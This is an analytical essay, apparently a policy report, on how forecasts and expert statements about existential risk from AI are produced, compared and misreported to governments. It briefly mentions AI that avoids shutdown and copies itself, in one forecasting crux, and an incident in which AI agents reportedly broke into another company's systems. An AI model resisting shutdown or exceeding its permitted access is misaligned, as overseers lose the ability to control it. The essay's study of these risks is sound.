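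Extending the impact scale would do more, because it needs only an estimate of deaths. If the fivefold steps continued past 1,000 deaths, the 2009 figure of 65,000 deaths would score 7, the old flu scenario 9 and the loss of the whole UK population 11. Likelihood also rises in fivefold steps, so the two scores could be added, with one extra point for impact offsetting one fewer for likelihood. Extinction with a likelihood of 0.2–1% would then total 13, the same as a pandemic that kills 750,000 people with a likelihood of 5–25%. On the present matrix both would score 5 for impact, and the pandemic would look far more urgent.

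## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the source of AI catastrophe figures

The five estimates scored against the UK register, from 0.1% to 25%, came from two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that researches how to make better predictions. The middle three came from a 2022 tournament. The lowest and highest, which Lohn cites, came from a 2023 follow-up and differ by a factor of 250.

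In both studies, researchers asked people for their degrees of belief and reported the median of each group. They did not calculate a probability from data about AI. The results therefore depend on who answered, how the question was worded, and whether people had a reason to answer carefully.

### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and their median forecast is the 3% that people quote as the experts' probability of extinction from AI.

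The experts were not a random sample of their fields. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a recruitment notice, invited interested people to fill in an online form. The experts included published AI researchers and think-tank generalists who already worked on existential risk. People who think extinction is a serious prospect were probably more willing to spend months discussing it.

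The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their estimates alone. They then discussed these estimates within their own group, and later in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments before making their final estimates.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, which is fewer than about one in 1.6 million of the people alive today. A disaster that left a million survivors would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction.

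Nobody can reward a forecaster in 2100 for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring instead. For questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own estimate and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' answers best got the highest scores. The hope is that people who weigh evidence well can also predict what other careful people will conclude. Participants could also win prizes for explaining their reasoning well.

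### What the forecasters said

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

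The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts also disagreed with each other. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, so some AI experts gave lower figures than the typical superforecaster. An adviser could give a minister the expert result in a form that shows this:

In 2022, 29 AI experts estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Half of them said 3% or more. A quarter said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more.

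Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that people look for evidence that supports their existing view when no result will ever embarrass them. They note in support that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those believers also overestimated how worried other participants were.

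People who did well at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower estimates. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the five best-scoring AI experts and 0.088% among the 16 best-scoring superforecasters. This is only weak evidence that the lower figures are more accurate, because superforecasters beat the experts only by better predicting what other superforecasters would say. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community who often discuss forecasts with each other, so the score may partly measure how well they know their colleagues.

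The two groups agreed more about spending than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters put AI second, behind nuclear weapons, only when asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on any of the risks. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. For an official allocating a budget, the agreement on spending may be more useful than either group's probability.

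### Pairing the worried with the sceptical

Some readers of the results thought the participants had not engaged properly with the arguments. Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that many of them had hardly encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction before. He doubted that they could absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

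The institute tested this in April and May 2023, in a study described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It recruited 11 "sceptics" who had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, who were expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. The medians of 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics therefore come from people chosen for their views, and neither group represents AI researchers or forecasters in general.

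The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

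| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the sceptics' arguments were not the main reason. Three of the six said they were encouraged by how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, because each side could accurately list the other's best arguments.

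The groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and that killing everyone would be very hard. The concerned group began from the record of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction. Participants could not tell from the evidence about AI which reference class to use. The concerned group was also readier to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see real examples of dangerous behaviour.

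A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that the concerned group may rely on theory because anyone predicting an unprecedented event has to, whereas a sceptic can point to history. Another reader replied that this was probably the explanation, but that the outcome still counts against the concerned group. That reader reasoned that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably not strong enough to overcome the usual failure rate of long arguments about the future. Both points are reasonable, but the reply depends on whether a good record on ordinary questions carries over to this one.

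### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", the researchers' term for questions whose answers would change a person's estimate of the long-term risk. Most of these questions were due to be settled by 2030. The participants and staff proposed about 250. For each of the best 33, participants estimated the probability of the event in question and the probability of existential catastrophe if it happened. They then studied four questions in more depth.

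The table shows the median answers to some of these questions. For comparison, the two groups' starting estimates of existential catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
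| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have studied the problem accept a theoretical way to make AI safe | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

The question about testers was one of the best shared cruxes. A finding that AI had these abilities would raise the typical sceptic's estimate tenfold, while years without such a finding would reassure the concerned group a little. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

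The gap could hardly close much faster, because consistent beliefs limit how much people can expect their estimates to change. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can give at most a 10% chance to her estimate ever reaching 1%. If she thought there was a 20% chance of that, her estimate should already be at least 20% of 1%, or 0.2%. So a minister who waits for evidence to bring the two camps together should expect most of the disagreement to remain in 2030.

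Apart from the question about testers, the groups wanted different evidence. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people whom the group trusts changing their minds would mean that something surprising had come to light. The sceptics would not change their estimates at all if the named safety researchers became less worried. The answers to some questions that officials often discuss, such as whether AI speeds up American economic growth or whether the US government requires tests before release, would not have changed the median person's estimate in either group.

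The two groups also disagreed less when the researchers asked about other outcomes or a longer period. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within a thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human lives very bad. They differed most on timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A minister who hears "0.12% by 2100" could therefore wrongly conclude that the sceptics think AI is safe. One sceptic wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%.

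### Surveys of AI researchers

The other common source is a series of surveys in which AI Impacts asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about the future of their field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Unlike the tournament, the survey asked for quick answers, with no discussion or scoring for accuracy. It also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures in which everyone survives but people no longer control their lives. Its results should therefore be higher than the tournament's even if both groups held identical views.

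Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question.

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 10% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 5% |

The second version had the highest median, twice that of the first. It should have been no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, and people could also use AI to kill each other. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The third version added a deadline, which should have lowered its median below the first's unless respondents thought the danger would come within a century anyway.

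Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves. But two advisers, one reporting that "AI researchers say 10%" and the other reporting 5%, may be quoting the same survey. A third could say 16%, because the mean answer to the first version was 16.2%. A minority of very high answers pulled that mean up to more than three times the median.

Critics also point to the response rate, because only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results exaggerate the worry in the field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that roughly 40% of respondents, or about 6% of everyone contacted, gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance. The true share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others agreed, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but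 the survey alone isn't enough to determine the true share. An earlier round in 2022 produced the same 5% and 10% medians for the two versions of the question without a deadline, so the answers are stable, but the same kinds of people may have replied both times.

The format of the answer can matter even more than the wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public gave far lower figures for AI extinction when asked for odds instead of percentages. A person who thinks extinction extremely unlikely may still write 1% or 5% if asked for a percentage, because those are the small percentages people normally use. Someone asked for odds can write "1 in a million" as easily as "1 in 100". The psychiatrists in the hospital study reacted differently to a risk depending on how someone else had expressed it, but here the format changed people's own estimates.

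This result gives officials reason to distrust public polls that ask for a percentage chance of extinction, but it doesn't show that the lower figures are right. Most people have never thought about the probability of extinction, and may be choosing a number that sounds small on whatever scale they are given. Experts and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, so the scale may influence their answers less.

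### The forecasters' record so far

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. On average across that question and three tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given what happened a 9.7% chance, and the experts 24.6%.

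Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The participants' estimates were better than those of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, although it still didn't clearly beat the rule of continuing the trend. This is a good reason to give a minister the median of a group instead of one adviser's number, at least for questions about the next few years.

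The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. So the results don't support telling ministers to trust the 0.38% because superforecasters are better at forecasting, or the 3% because the experts foresaw more AI progress. Critics who want governments to ignore such figures altogether can also cite this result. However, most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and they covered less than three years of a forecast that runs to 2100.

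The superforecasters' 0.38% may be out of date. Participants stopped updating their estimates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction by 2100 when asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. Since they underestimated the pace of progress, they might now give a higher figure. However, the sceptics in the follow-up barely changed their estimates in the spring of 2023, after GPT-4 had appeared. An adviser who quotes 0.38% in 2026 should at least give its date.

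The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Surveys since 2025

Newer surveys have not narrowed the range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas, and that those least familiar with them were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but worried people are also more likely to read them, and the survey can't separate these explanations. The 2026 expert panel gave most AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so it seems far more alarmed than the tournament's experts, who gave 0.35% for 2030. But the panel also counted large financial losses, while the tournament required the deaths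 of about 800 million people.

The choice of respondents can have an even larger effect. At a public event on AI extinction at Harvard University, organisers asked the audience a version of the first AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. People who go to such an event are likely to be worried about AI extinction already. But the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed to the difference.

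Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI language models from 33 developers the same question. Their answers centred on about 10%, twice the researchers' median. Language models learn from human writing, including articles that quote these same surveys, and developers then train them further in how to answer sensitive questions. Their 10% may therefore largely repeat what people had already said, though an official might take it for a second opinion from a large and neutral panel.

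## What AI scientists and companies have told governments, 2023 to 2026

Legislators are more likely to have heard a warning from a famous scientist or a company executive than to have read a forecasting study. The best-known of these warnings is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

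The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. They explained in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. The statement gave no probability, so someone who put extinction at 0.1% could sign next to someone who put it at 50%. Kent's colleagues had similarly agreed on "serious possibility" while meaning different odds. But the signatories were making a claim about priorities, which people can agree on while disagreeing about the odds. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the experts and the superforecasters both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000.

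The signatories put AI and nuclear war on the same list, without comparing how likely they were or how many people each would kill. The press release's own headline changed the claim, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* went a little further. An official who saw only the headlines could conclude that leading scientists thought the two equally probable.

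### Senators ask for a number

Senators heard warnings without numbers in spring 2023. At a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a sentence Altman had written years before, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind. Altman's wording was plain, but it ranked the threat above others without saying how likely it was, and Blumenthal replaced it with a threat he found easier to believe.

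In July, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the same subcommittee a more definite warning. He said that extrapolating from existing systems suggested a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI could supply the missing steps for large-scale biological attacks. He named an event, a period and a basis, so a senator could check in 2026 whether AI could do this, but "substantial" could have meant 5% or 60%.

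On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted a private forum on what his *Opening Statement* (2023) called the long-term risks of AI and "preventing doomsday scenarios". His office's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists guests including the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Bengio. People in the room told Axios that Schumer began by asking everyone for their p(doom). Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) quotes one participant who found it "kind of surreal" and said that the answers varied widely, or that people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed that the topic had come up but would not give his own number.

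The question was bound to produce scattered answers. Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, would be "disastrous for humanity". One guest could have taken that to mean extinction this century and another mass unemployment at any time. Christiano's estimates ranged from 11% to 46% depending on the definition. Schumer could have learned more by naming one event and one date and asking each guest to write down a number before anybody spoke, as the IPCC advises its authors to do.

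The public account then largely left out the disagreement. In his *Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer listed points he thought everyone could agree on, beginning with AI's great promise and its immediate and long-term risks if "left unchecked". He told reporters that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected. Senator Todd Young, a co-host, warned that it would be easy to describe the risk as either "doomsday level" or not, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Numerical estimates would have been one way to avoid that choice, but only if all the guests had been answering the same question.

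Sceptics also use imprecise language. At another meeting, Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told lawmakers "I don't think it's going to kill us", according to Representative Min's office. Taken literally, this puts the chance below 50%, and Hinton, who has said 10%, could truthfully say the same. Atkinson also said that the federal government should seriously fund AI safety research, which many of the worried experts want too. A legislator could have found out whether Atkinson and Hinton disagreed by asking Atkinson whether he meant 10% or one in a million.

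### Percentages from Hinton and Amodei

Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. His estimate includes an event and a deadline, which most public estimates lack. Puresource News, an anonymous website and a weak source, reports that he repeated the range in New York in mid-2026.

In 2024 Hinton said that his independent view was above 50%, and that he gave 10% to 20% to allow for the opinions of people who thought the risk was lower. That is reasonable, because someone who respects his colleagues should move towards their views. But an official who averaged his 10% to 20% with lower figures from other scientists would count the sceptics twice, since Hinton had already allowed for them. Officials who want to combine several experts' figures should ask each expert for the estimate they would give without knowing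 what anyone else thinks.

On a podcast in 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. That range combined the risks of AI systems going wrong, people or states misusing them, AI setting off conflicts, and societies failing to cope. At an Axios event in September 2025, he said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Hinton's range covers only extinction, while Amodei's covers much else, so Amodei's figure for extinction alone must be lower than his total, perhaps by a lot. Someone who hears both ranges could mistake them for agreement between two experts. Amodei also gave no time frame.

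In a public conversation with Senator Bernie Sanders in November 2025, Hinton said that people should treat all predictions, including his own, with heavy scepticism, according to Fortune (2025). He compared predicting AI to driving in fog, saying that people can see clearly for a year or two, but "10 years out, we have no ...". This is hard to reconcile with his 30-year forecast of 10% to 20%, unless the range is itself a way of saying that nobody knows, which a legislator who heard only the range would not guess.

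### "Maybe a year"

Sanders arranged for Hinton to speak to members of Congress on 16 September 2026. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan as a private, bipartisan session with the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026) confirms that the meeting took place behind closed doors.

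When asked how long lawmakers had to act, Geoffrey Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to an NBC report relayed in NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He also said researchers used to expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, in 30 to 50 years, and then in 10 to 20, but many of them now say "only a few years".

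The two remarks are consistent if safeguards take time. If superintelligence is three years away and governments need two years to write rules, pass them and make companies comply, lawmakers would have a year to start. Hinton did not give this calculation in the remarks NBC reported, and without the question he was answering, it is unclear what "a year" refers to.

Other outlets gave it several different meanings. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* turned it into a year "to control AI". In Turkey, Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* first reported it as the time left for safeguards, but later combined the quotation with his remark about superintelligence, making him seem to predict superintelligence within about a year. In India, the online description of Mathrubhumi's *AI-യെ നിയന്ത്രണ വിധേയമാക്കണോ?*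 (2026) presented him as warning that AI "could bypass human control within a year". An official whose staff collected this coverage would have seen three forecasts attributed to Hinton, none of which he had made.

Hinton gave no probability that things would go wrong if Congress missed the deadline. He came closest when he told reporters that AI "is going to get out of control unless we do something". That statement is conditional, but it expresses near certainty, far more than his earlier range of 10% to 20%. The two may be consistent, either because the earlier range already allows for governments doing something or because AI getting out of control would not always lead to extinction. Nobody seems to have asked him.

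Legislators used the warnings to support bills they already favoured. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers keep the technical ability to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, and he based his public argument on what AI could do. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to superintelligence could destroy humanity. Sumsub's *US Lawmakers Urge AI Safeguards After Researcher’s Warning* (2026) reports that his warning put the danger at the end of the decade. According to Common Dreams, Sanders then said he would introduce his bill because the technology's own builders "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity".

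The word "could" supports the off-switch bill better than it supports the ban on superintelligence. Keeping an off switch would sacrifice little, so a legislator might reasonably vote for it even if the chance of needing it were 0.1%. A ban would give up whatever medicine and economic growth superintelligence might bring, so whether it is worthwhile depends far more on how likely the harm is and how much of the risk the ban would remove.

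### Twenty-two authors and no probability

On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems might soon do most of the work of developing better AI systems. Progress that now takes years could then take months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion. The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity (InfoCom, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026), so their signatures do not mean that their employers agree.

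Chan and colleagues give no probability of an intelligence explosion. They write that it "could" happen, that the evidence is "preliminary and sometimes mixed", and, in a note, that the event is tricky to define precisely. They describe the evidence on each obstacle separately, reporting mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would slow an explosion and no direct evidence on whether long training runs would. This is close to what the IPCC asks authors to do when they don't understand a process well enough to give a likelihood.

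They do give numbers for what would follow if certain things were true. The most striking is that a year's progress at today's pace might take about five weeks. It comes from a model of how fast software improves once AI does all the research. Better software gives a company more or better automated researchers, who improve the software further, but ideas also get harder to find. A quantity called *r* shows which force wins. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up, and if it is below 1, progress fades. Earlier research on three areas of AI produced central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the average of the underlying estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. The first would take 4.5 months, so nine doublings would take

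4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that AI has fully automated the research, that *r* stays constant, and that nothing else slows progress. The value of *r* is very uncertain. For two of the three areas, its 90% range extends below 1, where there would be no explosion.

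Their date of mid-2028 is based on the length of task that AI systems can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024, after doubling about every seven months before that. "Some tentative extrapolations" of the faster trend suggest that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, about 21 months after the paper came out. In that time, the length would double seven times at the faster rate, making the tasks 128 times as long, but only three times at the older rate, making them eight times as long.

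The conditions mostly disappeared when others repeated the claims.

| What Chan and colleagues wrote | How others reported it |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion | AI models that can improve themselves "will create" one (Axios) |
| A year's progress might take five weeks, given full automation, a steady *r* and no other bottleneck | "In one scenario", a year's advances could take "a matter of weeks" (Axios) |
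| One company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's | One company will be able to do so once models reach expert level (Axios) |
| Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028 | The researchers thought AI could automate most such projects within two years (iNews24) |

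Olson (2026) wrote the Axios article, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, and 정 (2026) wrote the article in South Korea's iNews24, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*. Further down, Olson reported that the authors considered an intelligence explosion "far from certain" and listed the main obstacles, but someone who read only the first few paragraphs would have seen a prediction. Other reporters were more careful. For example, Stan (2026) kept the word "could" in *The window for action may close*.

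The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary for policymakers "including heads of government". It omits both the five weeks and mid-2028 and keeps "could" throughout. That is probably wise, since neither figure means much without its assumptions. But a head of government who wants to know how likely an intelligence explosion is will find only that the evidence is preliminary and that "some experts" think AI research could be fully automated within a few years. It matters which experts, because Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies.

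Chan and colleagues want governments to make companies report how much of their research AI carries out, how fast their systems improve, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Economists could use those figures to estimate *r* much more accurately. Few of the other warnings include a way to reduce the uncertainty.

### Risk words in company reports

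Companies also publish their own judgements of risk, in language that is more official but not much clearer. Anthropic rated its overall risk "very low" in July 2026 and "low" in September. Neither term appears on the American, British or IPCC likelihood scales. The IPCC uses both terms for confidence, so an official used to climate reports could take "low" to mean that Anthropic had little evidence.

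A risk rating also usually combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. "Low" might describe a small chance of a huge disaster or a fair chance of a minor one. Unless each word has a published range, an official can learn that the rating went up but not whether the danger rose by a tenth or tenfold. The change still matters, because a company has little reason to describe its own products as riskier unless it believes they are. An official could reasonably ask what changed in those two months and what would raise the rating again.

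Amodei's 25% and his company's "low" need not conflict, because the company's rating covers the systems it has now, while Amodei was talking about the whole future of the technology. A minister who hears both in one week could easily conclude that one of the statements is insincere.

OpenAI's wording changed faster. In August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. In OpenAI's published safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, "Critical" describes what a model can do, not the probability that anyone will be harmed. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold.

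In American intelligence estimates, "cannot rule out" once marked an unlikely event, so anyone who knew the phrase from there would have been misled by OpenAI's use of it. A company applying safety rules can mean that it has failed to show that the model is below the risk threshold and will therefore take precautions. OpenAI did pause internal work on the model where that work didn't meet stricter controls. On this reading, OpenAI was announcing a decision without estimating the odds, and its staff may privately have thought the chance was 20% or 90%. When a company tells an official that it cannot rule something out, the official can usefully ask what it has done as a result and what probability its own staff would give.

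### The statements side by side

The table shows what each statement contains by itself, before anyone asks the speaker to explain it.

| Statement | Event | Period | Condition | Basis | Word or number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Human extinction from AI | None | None | Signatories' judgement | "Global priority" |
| Amodei to senators, July 2023 | AI supplies missing steps for large biological attacks | 2–3 years | Trends continue | Extrapolation from existing systems | "Substantial risk" |
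| Amodei, podcast, 2023 | Disaster on the scale of civilisation | None | None | Personal judgement | 10–25% |
| Hinton, radio, 2024 | Human extinction from AI | 30 years | None | Own view, adjusted for others' | 10–20% |
| Hinton to Congress, September 2026 | Time to act runs out | About a year | None | Personal judgement | "Maybe a year" |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Intelligence explosion | None | AI automates AI research | Trends and an economic model | "Could" |
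| OpenAI, August 2026 | Model has reached "Critical" | Already | None | Company's assessment | "Cannot rule out" |
| Anthropic, July and September 2026 | Not named in the rating | None | None | Company's assessment | "Very low", then "low" |

The only two percentages in the table rest on personal judgement. The statements backed by data, Amodei's on biological attacks and the paper on an intelligence explosion, describe the risk in words. Researchers who have studied a subject closely may be more aware of what they don't know and so less willing to give a number, while someone speaking on the radio risks less by giving one. An official who considers only the percentages would be relying on the least documented warnings.

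### A figure or a defined phrase

An adviser with five minutes to brief a minister has to choose between a phrase and a number. The case for a phrase is strongest when the minister knows the scale it comes from. British officials who use the probability yardstick every week can hear "highly unlikely" and think of 10–20%. By using a phrase, the adviser also avoids claiming more precision than they have, and a group can agree on a phrase more easily than on a number.

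But that yardstick's defined phrases can mislead officials about AI. Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction matches the British range for "highly unlikely", so an adviser could correctly tell a minister that Hinton thinks AI is highly unlikely to wipe out humanity. Few ministers would realise from this that he was alarmed, or that the risk he described was many times higher than anything a government would accept from a nuclear power station.

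Numbers also seem to survive retelling better than words do. "Could" became "will", and "tentative extrapolations" became the researchers' own opinion, while Hinton's "year" remained a year in every version. The number came loose from its event, however, and reporters attached it to a different one. These are a few examples and not a systematic count, but they suggest that an adviser who gives a figure should say the event and the date in the same breath:

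> I think there is a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years if governments do nothing new. That is my judgement, not a measurement, and some good forecasters say less than 1%.

The two sentences take under 20 seconds to say. The minister may well remember only "10 to 20%", so the adviser should also leave a written copy. An adviser who has no defensible figure can follow Kent's rule and call the event "possible", then explain what would have to happen first.

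A defined scale makes more sense in documents that a company or government publishes every few months. Readers then have time to learn the terms and can measure a change from "very low" to "low". Anthropic could print a range beside each rating, as American intelligence agencies can, so that officials could see whether the risk in September was twice or 50 times the risk in July.

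## The 2024 argument that governments should ignore these figures

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on figures such as Hinton's 10% to 20%. They say that forecasts of human extinction from AI are mostly guesses, which look like measurements because they come as numbers. They object when a government relies on these forecasts to decide what other people may do, but not when researchers make them or companies use them.

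### Justifying a probability to the public

A government that acts on a forecast has to explain the forecast to the people its action burdens, because they can't opt out the way people can decline to bet on a horse race. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that a state should not restrict freedom because of a disputed belief that reasonable people can reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the open release of AI models, in which a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, change and run it. Researchers and small companies benefit from this, and a ban would make them give it up because of a danger that may never appear. They could fairly ask why the government believes in the danger, and "a forecaster said 10%" would not be much of an answer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if they announced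 an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence before doing anything.

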